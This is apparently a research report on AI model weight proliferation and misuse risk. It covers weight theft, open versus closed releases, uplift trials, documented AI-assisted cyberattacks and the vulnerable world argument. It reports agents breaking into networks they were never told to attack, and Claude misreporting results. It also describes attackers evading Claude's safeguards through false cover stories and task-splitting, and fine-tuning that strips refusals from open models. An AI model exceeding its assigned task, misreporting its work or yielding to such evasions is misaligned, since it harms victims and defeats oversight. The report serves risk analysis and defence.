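Theft can also add a dangerous holder without anyone noticing. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the attacks by well-resourced states that they knew of had never become public. A state that steals weights has good reason to keep them secret, both to hide the theft and to keep rivals from getting the model.

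In 2024, RAND thought that security level 5 was not yet possible, and that reaching it would probably require help from government security agencies. Evidence of progress at the lower levels since then is thin. Meta has promised to limit access to its unreleased frontier weights to staff "whose job function requires" it, according to VentureBeat. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4, but acknowledged that laboratories don't publish this information. If that estimate was right, many of these laboratories could stop most ordinary hackers but might still lose their weights to an insider, a large criminal group or a state.

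RAND has since extended its work to the methods developers use to make better models. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that a company can keep weights on a few secure servers, but knowledge of its methods is spread across code, documents, conversations and employees' memories. They think most leading developers may already use the basic protections for this knowledge. Someone who steals the methods could use them to train a similar model, given enough data and computing power. This would create a new set of weights without changing how many people hold the original ones.

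How much a leak matters depends on what got out. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that an accidental data leak in March 2026 revealed that Anthropic was testing a more capable model than any it had released. Knowing that a model exists doesn't let anyone run it, and a stolen API key works only until the provider cancels it.

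### Do closed weights only seem safe?

In its response to NTIA's questions about open weights, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argued for keeping weights in few places. According to MIRI (2024), wider deployment, such as putting a model on consumer devices, creates more authorised holders who could share the weights and more targets for thieves. It also makes each location harder to protect, because a developer with only a few locations can take more security measures at each one.

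The overall chance of a theft depends on both the number of places that hold the weights and the chance of theft at each place, and when the chances are small, these effects roughly multiply. If a developer doubles the number of places without spending more on security, and each place becomes twice as likely to suffer a theft, the overall chance is about four times as high. If the developer spends enough to protect every new place as well as the old ones, the overall chance still about doubles.

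Meta, however, argued to NTIA that closed models create "an illusion of security" because their weights can also escape through leaks, security failures or extraction attacks, in which someone reconstructs a model by studying its answers. It cited the March 2024 arrest of a man accused of stealing AI trade secrets from Google as an example of an insider attack, though that case is not known to have involved the theft of a model's weights.

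Meta also argued that if a closed model got out, only its developer would know enough about it to limit the damage, because outsiders would never have had the chance to look for its weaknesses. With an open-weight model, many people can search for problems from the start. Meta compared this to ordinary software, where security researchers share information about how to fix a flaw and assume that attackers already know about it.

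Closed weights are less risky than open ones, even though they can be stolen. A developer that keeps its weights closed might have a 5% chance of having them stolen in a year, while one that publishes them gives them to everyone on the first day. Even if the closed weights eventually leak, the delay gives people time to prepare. Meta is right that people may not use this time well if they know nothing about the model, but outsiders can learn a lot through hosted access or by testing the model on the developer's machines. MIRI called for more investment in ways to do research without holding the weights.

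The comparison with software also has limits. Meta's examples of flaws that open-source developers fixed include Heartbleed, a bug in widely used encryption software. RAND notes that attackers had reportedly exploited Heartbleed for months before it became public, and that many systems remained vulnerable long after a fix was available. Open-weight models are even harder to repair, as Meta acknowledged, because their developers can't issue patches.

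MIRI has the stronger argument about how likely weights are to escape, because adding holders and locations creates more ways for them to escape. Meta's argument is about how bad an escape would be. It is a reason for developers of closed models to let outsiders test the models in advance and to plan for a leak, but a much weaker reason to publish the weights.

### What can slow the spread

The largest models take up terabytes of storage, and RAND expects this to make theft easier to detect or prevent. Size alone doesn't slow copying much. At the speed Presser downloaded LLaMA from Meta, copying a terabyte would take about 76 minutes. But if the developer's hardware let only one megabyte a second leave the system, it would take more than 11 days, giving security staff much longer to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits were very useful and would hardly affect legitimate work,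 while others thought they would be ineffective and seriously disruptive.

A limit like this protects only the developer's own copy. A recipient who already has the files can send them out as fast as their connection allows. Presser had expected distribution to be expensive because hosting companies usually charge for each gigabyte downloaded, but Cloudflare had a service without that charge. BitTorrent also avoids most of the cost, because downloaders send the files to each other. Mistral released Mixtral this way, and the download was 87 gigabytes, according to Willison.

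People can also make the files smaller by quantising the model, which means storing each number in fewer bits. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per number, but only about 35 gigabytes at four. Quantising usually makes a model somewhat worse, but the leaked Mistral model still performed well in tests after someone had quantised it.

Hardware limits who can run a model more than who can copy it. Presser estimated that people could run the largest LLaMA model on a single specialised chip that cost about $2 an hour to rent. On 10 March 2023, a week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, free software that made it easier to run LLaMA on ordinary computers. Today's largest models need far more computing power than LLaMA did, so many people with a copy couldn't run it at home. They could still keep the files until they had access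 to better hardware, or pass them to someone who already had it.

A lack of practical knowledge slowed people down for only a few days. Many early users thought LLaMA was a bad model because its replies were poor. Presser found that the default settings in Meta's code partly caused the poor replies, changed them and got much better results. Once Presser shared the new settings, everyone else could copy them.

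Takedown requests give companies such as Hugging Face and GitHub a legal reason to delete copies of the weights, and these deletions mainly hinder casual users. But Meta's request to GitHub concerned a script for downloading the weights, and removing the script did not affect the copies people had already made.

A developer could instead try to make leaked weights useless on unauthorised machines. MIRI describes research on hardware-specific models, which would run only on certain restricted chips. RAND's experts strongly supported a related idea, confidential computing, in which a chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that the machine's operator can't read. RAND judged in 2024 that this was feasible in the near term but not yet ready for everyday use with AI models.

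This could allow a developer to send a model's encrypted files to 1,000 organisations without giving any of them a copy they could run elsewhere, so none would be a holder in the sense that matters for misuse. But the protection would have to withstand people who have the chips in their own buildings and plenty of time to attack them. RAND lists breaking into secure hardware among the methods a thief might use. If one of these people extracted an unencrypted copy and published it, anyone with suitable hardware could run the model. The developer would also have to add the protection before sending out the first copy, since it can't encrypt files that people already have.

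## What a malicious holder needs besides the weights

Someone who has a model's weights and wants to cause serious harm still needs computing power to run the model, and enough skill to set it up and act on its answers. Some crimes also require materials, such as laboratory equipment for making a virus. And the person has to avoid getting caught until the harm is done. A capable malicious holder can manage all of this.

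If *c* is the share of malicious holders who are capable, the expected number of capable malicious holders is

N × p × c

Suppose a million people hold the weights, one in 10,000 of them is malicious, and one in 100 of those is capable of carrying out the harm. The release then reaches 100 malicious holders, of whom one on average is capable. Suppose the same million people then get a stronger model, which makes half of the malicious holders capable. The expected number of capable malicious holders rises from one to 50, although the number of holders and their intentions haven't changed. The number of holders would have to fall to 20,000 to bring it back to one.

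The capable share, *c*, depends on several steps. If half of the malicious holders could get enough computing power, a fifth of those had the skill, a fifth of the skilled ones could get the materials, and half of those could avoid detection, *c* would be 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5, or one in 100. If a better model gave everyone the skill, *c* would rise only to one in 20, because many holders would still fail at the other steps. For a cyberattack, which may need no materials beyond a computer and an internet connection, the same improvement would raise *c* from one in 20 to one in four.

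Each fraction must be measured among the people who got through the earlier steps. If 10% of malicious holders have the skill and 10% have the materials, multiplying the two gives 1%. But professional biologists tend to have both, and if the same people make up both groups, the right answer is 10%. Multiplying separate estimates could therefore understate the risk tenfold.

Some capable malicious holders could have done the harm without the model. If one in 200 malicious people could do it with other tools, the first release above adds only half a capable attacker on average, because the other half would have been capable anyway. The marginal risk depends on how much the model raises *c*.

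### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could retrain an existing model but couldn't build a comparable one from scratch.

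The researchers then trained the model as such an attacker might. They brought its refusals of harmful requests close to zero without making it noticeably less capable. They also trained versions to be as good as possible at biology or hacking. They compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with o3, one of OpenAI's closed models.

In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the rest. On tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3. It was generally the best of the open-weight models, but on most tests another open-weight model scored close to the unaltered gpt-oss. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

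The hacking results were weaker. No version of gpt-oss beat o3, and no model could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. Extra training on hacking hardly helped, because the model mostly failed for general reasons, such as misjudging time limits or giving up too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts in private when looking for flaws in downloaded software, but would probably attract attention by making them against a live system.

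OpenAI reported that its internal safety group had concluded the altered model did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, "High" means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI then released the weights. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add a little to what people could already do in biology with open-weight models.

That comparison probably overstated how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to other open-weight models, because the researchers did not give those models the same malicious training. But a real attacker might have better data or tools than the researchers did, so the study could also have underestimated what gpt-oss could do.

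METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the study's methods before the release and made 17 recommendations (METR, 2025). OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published its thresholds for "High" capability, so outsiders couldn't check how close the altered model had come to them. METR also had to work under a nondisclosure agreement and let OpenAI review its account before publication.

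### What has changed since gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each one added only a little. Open-weight models have since become much better at hacking. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, and found that its hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model that Anthropic had released only four months earlier.

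CAISI found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32% on a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, higher than GLM-5.2. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had it attack a simulated company network. According to TechInformed, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. The agencies concluded that it could attack small and weakly defended company systems by itself if given direction and initial access to the network.

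Other tests show the same trend. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a set of long hacking scenarios, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Kimi K3 has since solved some of them. Open-weight models still trail the best closed ones, but the lag is short. On one long simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released less than seven months before it, according to AISI results quoted in Clark's *Import AI 465* (2026).

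OpenAI's imagined attacker had to train gpt-oss to stop refusing. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block the agencies' offensive hacking requests, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, so an attacker would have fewer refusals to remove. GLM-5.2 also helped with developing attacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the US models CAISI compared it with. The favourable result for gpt-oss is therefore poor evidence about the open-weight models people can download now.

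### What uplift trials have found

Tests like these measure a model's capabilities, but *c* depends on what people can do with the model. In an uplift trial, researchers give some participants access to AI, withhold it from others, and compare how well the two groups do.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of laboratory work, which ran from June to August 2025. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Their tasks together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the procedures, but everyone could use the internet, and half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests.

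Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. AI seemed to help with parts of the work. For example, 69% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it, though this difference could be due to chance. From the combined results, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.6.

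Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. But the participants' experience may explain why the effect wasn't larger. The models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences or chemicals, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

About 6% of these novices, nine in all, learned the core laboratory work in eight weeks, whether or not they had AI. This suggests that a lack of laboratory skill won't stop every determined beginner. But the 6% figure isn't an estimate of *c*, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, and the tasks stopped well short of making a weapon.

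AI helps novices much more when the work is on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The contrast with laboratory work fits the view in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for untrained people. A model can explain how to keep cells alive, but the person still has to do it. An estimate of *c* based only on written tests would probably be too high.

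In cybersecurity, the best evidence comes from two RAND studies that used the same challenges. In one of them, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) tested 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. The participants, half of whom had AI, attempted three chains of hacking tasks. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody finished the harder chains with or without AI, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

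Half of the trial's participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and many of them had to ask several more times. A holder who has removed the refusals wouldn't have this problem, so the trial may understate how much an open-weight model of the same ability would help.

It was soon out of date for another reason. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) retried the challenges with Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models carry out tasks on a computer on their own. Using models available in April 2026 and simple instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking, Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The earlier participants had eight hours, and nearly all of them failed the harder challenges.

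One of those models was Opus 4.6, which CAISI found similar to GLM-5.2 in hacking ability. So people who can run GLM-5.2 may have had comparable help since June 2026, without a provider monitoring them. For attacks like the ones in these challenges, lack of skill may hardly be a barrier anymore. But the challenges had no defenders who could notice an attack and respond, so the results give little evidence of how many attackers would avoid detection.

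### Different kinds of attacker

The trials mostly tested beginners, but malicious holders could range from lone amateurs to intelligence services. Zhang proposes describing potential attackers by six attributes, each with four or five levels.

| Attribute | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | Uses existing chatbots and apps | Makes breakthroughs in the field |
| Knowledge of the harmful subject | None | Mastery and original ideas |
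| Organisation | One person or a few people | An institution of 100 or more |
| Equipment and facilities | What anyone can buy or use | Large, purpose-built facilities |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time | Under a day | Six months or more |

Developers would choose a level for each attribute before testing a model, so that others could see which attackers the results apply to. Zhang found that many companies' safety policies use terms such as "low skilled" without explaining them. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek have mostly not published descriptions of attackers.

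One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised researcher with graduate training in microbiology and access to a university laboratory, but very little money. Another is a group of five criminals who have money and know how to use AI, but know little about their targets and want to be paid within a week. The researcher already knows the biology and might want help planning, while the criminals need a model to fill gaps in their knowledge. Zhang suggests testing the first case with PhD holders, since a trial with undergraduates could miss the help that matters to a trained biologist.

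The attacker in OpenAI's study was much richer than most terrorists. Zhang cites research on 40 terrorist plots in western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in today's money. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which spent about $69 million on its sarin programme, was an exception. But if an attack needed the kind of retraining OpenAI tried, very few malicious holders could pay for it.

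### Does the size of a model keep out small groups?

Tse and colleagues argue that misuse of the largest open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced attackers, because running and fine-tuning these models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. They divide users into ordinary people who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers who can modify a model on a single machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources like an AI developer's. If they are right, *c* is close to zero for most malicious people who download such a model.

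The hardware can be expensive. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026). Even at four bits per parameter, its weights would take up about 1.4 terabytes. Zhang puts the price of a specialised chip with 80 gigabytes of memory at roughly $40,000. Holding the weights in memory would take at least 18 of these chips, at a total cost of about $720,000.

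But an attacker could rent the chips. If each cost $3 an hour, 18 of them would cost about $1,300 a day, or $9,000 a week, which many small groups could afford. However, the rental company would have a record of the payment and could cut off the customer. The group would also need someone able to run the model across several machines. Fine-tuning it would take even more computing power and skill.

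Fine-tuning has also become cheaper. Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, describe a method that cut the number of parameters to adjust in one large model by a factor of about 10,000. They argue that some small groups want to carry out an attack but find it too costly, so more will go ahead as the cost falls. They accept that cheaper fine-tuning also helps defenders, who might make attacks harder, but think attackers' costs would fall overall. They do not estimate by how much, and did not think the models of 2023 were much use for their main example, a chemical attack.

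An attacker may not need the largest model either. The Decoder reported in 2026 that open-weight models could hack as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, at a fraction of the cost. Wallace and colleagues think even small open-weight models might eventually reach OpenAI's "High" level.

The argument about resources is therefore strongest for the newest and largest models, and for attackers who need to retrain them. It weakens over time because the computing power needed for a given level of ability keeps getting cheaper. *c* can go on rising for years after a release, even if nobody else downloads the model.

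### How one skilled holder can supply the rest

A skilled holder who publishes an altered model removes some obstacles for other malicious holders. Multiplying N, *p* and *c* leaves this out, because it assumes each malicious holder must overcome every obstacle alone.

In the release to a million people, 100 holders are malicious and on average one of them is capable, so there is a 63% chance that at least one is. Suppose any capable malicious holder would publish an altered model that made half of the other malicious holders capable. Then there is a 37% chance that nobody can carry out the harm and a 63% chance that about 50 people can. The average rises from one to about 32, but the actual number is unlikely to be close to 32.

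The supplier doesn't have to be malicious. Wallace and colleagues note that people have published "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models, and some of those people probably just dislike refusals. If one holder in 10,000 would publish such a version, a release to a million people would almost certainly lead to one, while a release to 500 would have about a 5% chance of producing one. A developer that publishes a model's weights should assume that someone will remove the refusals and share the result.

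Publishing a version with new dangerous abilities takes more work, but someone could also do it without meaning harm. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining on a model and then releases the new weights. Someone with very little money could then download a model they could never have made. OpenAI's study left out this possibility because the start-up might have more resources than the attacker the study assumed.

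A supplier can also keep the altered weights and sell access to them, as a seller of deepfake tools might. The customers don't hold the weights, so they aren't included in N. If one of 500 organisations given the weights started such a business, it could serve thousands of criminals. But the police have a better chance of stopping a service than a published file, because a service needs working servers and a way to take payments.

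Criminals shared tools long before AI. Sperisen and colleagues note that unskilled hackers used to depend on malicious code written by better programmers. A supplier can easily copy software for breaking into a network, but can't copy a laboratory or the practice needed to work in one. With 100 malicious holders and the fractions used earlier, if a supplier solved the skill problem for everyone, about 25 could attack a network. Only about five could make a virus, because most of the others still couldn't get the materials.

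## How a few people can cause large harm

Of the 100 malicious holders in the last example, about 25 could attack a network and about five could make a virus. The expected damage per attacker is the number of attacks each one makes, multiplied by the share that succeed and the damage each success causes. Someone who attacks ten companies, gets into a fifth of them and costs each victim $100,000 does $200,000 of damage. If software lets the same person attack 1,000 companies equally well, the damage rises to $20 million. The developer would have to cut the number of attackers by 99% to bring the total damage back to its earlier level.

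### What multiplies one person's damage

Someone who has worked out how to break into one website can try the same method on thousands of others. Adjusting the method to each new target used to take the most work, and AI now does much of that. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking attacker who found a way into one AI company's systems, then tried it on about 30 such companies in four days, with small changes for each.

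AI can also do work that used to require accomplices. Every extra person in a plot might back out, talk or get caught. If each has a 10% chance of doing so, a plot with ten people stays intact only 35% of the time, and a plot with two stays intact 81% of the time. Using a hosted model adds one possible witness, because the provider can see the requests and call the police, but a plotter who holds the weights avoids this. It is harder to judge how much AI will help groups coordinate. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) treats such help as a realistic possibility, but as the most uncertain of the ways AI could increase the harm from catastrophic terrorism.

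An attacker can also harm many victims by breaching a single target. One criminal described in Anthropic's report, suspected of links to the ShinyHunters extortion collective, broke into a company that provides software to other businesses and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

Damage can grow even faster when the weapon spreads by itself. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. It reached an estimated 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet at the time, and a design mistake made it far more disruptive than Morris seems to have intended. Once a contagious virus is spreading, the number of people who fall ill likewise depends little on how many people released it.

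An AI agent (a program that uses a model to carry out tasks on its own) might spread more flexibly than Morris's program, because it could look for a different way into each machine. Agents can already break into systems that nobody told them to attack. In 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta broke into hundreds of company and government networks in the United States and Australia, according to *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026). The provider of a hosted model can stop every copy of an agent that depends on it by cutting off access. An agent that carries its own weights would be harder to stop, but it would have to find machines that could run them. Few computers have room for the 1.4 terabytes that Kimi K3 needs. A small open-weight model would fit on many more, though it would be worse at hacking.

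### Attacks on record

The best-documented attacks by small groups using AI are cybercrimes. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, helped with the break-ins, disguised malicious software and sorted the stolen files. It also analysed the victims' finances to decide how much ransom to demand. The criminal then threatened to publish the data unless the victims paid ransoms of $75,000 to more than $500,000. Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone paid, so these figures don't measure losses.

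Three months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. The operators got past Claude's safeguards by claiming to work for cybersecurity firms and giving it small tasks that each looked legitimate. They chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work.

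If people do only 10% to 20% of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. The gain was probably smaller here, because Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery, and the operators had to check everything. Anthropic describes the group as well resourced and doesn't say how many people it had, so the case is better evidence of how much work AI can take over than of what a small group can do.

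The clearest case of 2026 involved one person, a French-speaking hacktivist who used Claude in the spring to attack European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the attacker had broken into at least 14. One break-in yielded about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The attacker combined stolen data with material from older leaks and built a site where anyone could search by name for people linked to a political movement.

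| Case | Known attackers | What the AI did | Targets | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, 2025 | One | Helped at every stage, from finding targets to writing ransom notes | At least 17 organisations | Stolen medical, financial and government records; six-figure ransom demands |
| Chinese espionage, 2025 | Number not given | 80–90% of the tactical work | About 30, with a handful breached | Stolen account details and internal data |
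| French-speaking hacktivist, 2026 | One | Helped write new attack code, ran agents, built the search site | 42, with at least 14 breached | 12–26 gigabytes of stolen databases; people's political links exposed |
| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliate, 2026 | Number not given | Nearly all of the work | One software provider and about 200 of its customers | Stolen customer data and login tokens |
| Group in Changsha, China, 2026 | Several, including two undergraduates | Searched for software flaws, wrote attack code, scouted networks | About 50 organisations | Stolen student and citizen records |

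These are the most notable cases Anthropic found, so they don't show what a typical criminal achieves with AI. They also don't show how much the same people could have done without it. The methods were mostly familiar, such as stolen passwords and unpatched software, and a person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious break-ins. Even so, one person got into 14 organisations within about a month, and Anthropic thinks that a year earlier, campaigns like this would have needed many skilled operators. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) also warns against judging how dangerous attackers are by their technical sophistication.

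More output doesn't always cause more damage. A French advertising agency used Claude to help fill about 70 fake news websites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but hardly anyone seems to have read them.

All of these attackers used Claude as a hosted model, so none of them needed the weights. Anthropic could ban their accounts, though the hacktivist kept going for a month by switching between API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. Someone with the weights of a similar model wouldn't need to steal keys or worry about a ban, but would probably have to use a model some months behind the best hosted ones.

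The cases show what a few people can do with AI, but not how much open weights would add or that criminals avoid open-weight models, because Anthropic can see only how people use its own models and open-weight developers have no comparable records. Some of the attackers used free software that uses a model to automate the steps of an attack, an approach that doesn't require a hosted model.

### Most of the damage comes from a few attacks

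In 2017 Russian military hackers hid malicious code, later called NotPetya, in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It spread automatically through company networks and shut down businesses around the world. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. If all 17 victims of the 2025 extortion campaign had each paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, or about 1/1,200 of the damage from NotPetya.

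Statisticians call losses like these heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme events are common enough to account for much of the total. Deaths from terrorism follow the same pattern. In *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events*, Aaron Clauset and Ryan Woodard (2013) studied 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, almost six times as many as the next deadliest. Given the pattern of the other attacks, Clauset and Woodard estimated an 11% to 35% chance of at least one that large during the period, so September 11 was unusual but does not need a separate explanation.

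Among attacks that kill more than about ten people, the chance that an attack kills at least *x* people is roughly proportional to

x^(−1.4)

Attacks that kill at least ten people are therefore about 25 times as common as attacks that kill at least 100, which are in turn about 25 times as common as attacks that kill at least 1,000. If the pattern held exactly, the deadliest 1% of these attacks would cause about 27% of the deaths, and the deadliest 10% would cause about half.

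The number of attackers still matters under this pattern. With 100 times as many attacks, the expected number of deaths would be 100 times as high, and the deadliest attack would typically kill about 27 times as many people. But a small group of attackers could do more harm than a much larger one if the only extreme attack came from the small group. A few years without a disaster are also weak evidence that the average damage is low, since rare events account for most of the average.

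The formula describes attacks with bombs, guns and hijacked aircraft. A weapon that spreads by itself might follow a different pattern, so we can't use the formula to estimate how bad an AI-enabled attack could be. To see what happens when a group tries to cause extreme harm, we need to look at a real case.

### Aum Shinrikyo

In the 1990s, Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult led by Shoko Asahara, wanted to kill people on a huge scale. It had thousands of followers, trained scientists, a compound near Mount Fuji and the money to build a factory for the nerve agent sarin. In *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), Richard Danzig and colleagues reconstructed its weapons programmes, partly from interviews with imprisoned members.

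The biological attacks all failed. From 1990 the cult sprayed what it believed was botulinum toxin in and around Tokyo, with no known victims. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax from the roof of one of its buildings, and neighbours complained about the smell. Later genetic tests matched the anthrax to an animal vaccine strain that was essentially harmless to people, and the spraying equipment worked badly.

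The chemical programme did better. In June 1994 members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto and killed eight people. But the factory meant to make tonnes of it leaked and never worked as planned. On 1 January 1995 a newspaper reported that investigators had found traces of sarin near the compound, and the cult destroyed most of its stock. In March, expecting a police raid, it hurriedly made a small, impure batch. Five members released it from plastic bags on the Tokyo subway, while five others drove. The attack killed 13 people and injured thousands.

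A rich organisation with a willing leader and years to prepare killed 21 people in its two main sarin attacks. This is strong evidence that a group needs more than intent and money to commit mass murder.

Today's AI could have removed some of the obstacles. The scientists might have learned from a model that their anthrax strain was harmless, or used it to find faults in the factory's process. Asahara might also have used it to get a second opinion, since the cult gave important jobs to loyal members who lacked the right experience, and members had reasons not to bring him bad news. But a model couldn't have supplied a more dangerous strain, given the staff years of laboratory practice, or stopped the smells from reaching the neighbours. The subway attack was crude largely because the cult feared the police, which better technical advice would have done little to change.

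Cyberattacks have fewer of these obstacles. An attacker can test malicious software on a private copy of the target system as often as necessary, without poisoning anyone or attracting attention. Aum's record is therefore more reassuring about biological weapons than about hacking, though Danzig and colleagues did not find it very reassuring even about biological weapons. They compared the risk from such groups to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty but some are loaded.

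### The vulnerable world argument

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) considers what would happen if the obstacles disappeared. It compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most are beneficial or mixed, but there might be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large facilities, but Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way for anyone to make one at home from glass, metal and a battery.

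The part of the argument that concerns small groups has four premises:

1. If technology keeps advancing, someone will eventually discover a cheap and easy way for a few people to cause mass destruction.
2. Among billions of people, there will always be some who would use it, even if they had nothing to gain or would die themselves.
3. Governments can't watch people closely enough to stop nearly all of these attempts.
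4. Countries can't reliably agree on a worldwide ban and enforce it, so people will be able to get the technology somewhere.

If all four premises are true, the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade. This holds only if governments remain as weak as the last two premises describe. Bostrom therefore considers far stronger policing and global governance, including constant surveillance of everyone, but recognises that a government could abuse such powers. He thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he doesn't claim that it is true.

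Critics of the second premise can point out that very few people want mass destruction. Righetti estimated that about 0.01 in a million people in the general population would try to make a virus for an attack each year. Applied to all 8 billion people, that rate would still mean about 80 people a year. Their rarity protects us if the attack requires a PhD, because hardly any of the 80 would have one, but it protects us much less against Bostrom's homemade nuclear weapon.

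Terrorists have also been slow to adopt new weapons. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* argues that terrorist groups are rarely innovative and usually short of resources, so the effect of AI is likely to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Broekaret and Clarke, who study how Islamic State adopts technology, are also wary of alarm, but advise counterterrorism agencies not to overlook rare extreme events or open-source models. Both views are based on how most groups behave, but one exception is enough to support Bostrom's argument. Aum was exceptional in its ambition, though not in its results.

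The first premise is the most doubtful. Aum's failures show how many things have to go right in an attack, and Righetti treats making a virus, releasing it and starting an epidemic as separate steps, any of which can fail. The evidence on AI's help with planning is mixed. According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, a 2024 RAND study found no statistically significant improvement in plans for biological attacks, while RAND researchers argued in December 2025 that current models do increase the risk. The two assessments used different methods and measured different outcomes. Overall, the evidence suggests that today's AI models aren't a black ball for biology, but it doesn't refute a premise about what people might eventually invent.

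One objection to the third premise is that police do detect preparations. *“Tell me how to make a bomb”*, from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, reports that police in Montreal arrested a teenager in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack, possibly with the help of AI. But Japanese investigators found traces of sarin near Aum's compound months before the subway attack and still didn't raid it in time. Even good policing might not be enough for the worst weapons. If police have a 90% chance of stopping each of 20 plots, they will stop 18 on average, but there is an 88% chance that at least one gets through. A country can survive that if the plots are bombings, but probably not if any one of them could devastate civilisation.

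The number of holders still matters under this argument. If a model made mass destruction easy, each extra holder would raise the chance of a disaster, so its developer would have good reason to keep the number low.

### Forecasts of a first major attack

Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* in October 2026. It contains nine falsifiable predictions about how a first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack might happen, and two hypothetical scenarios. Its authors include the computer scientist Stephen Casper and Antonia Juelich, who studies terrorists' use of AI.

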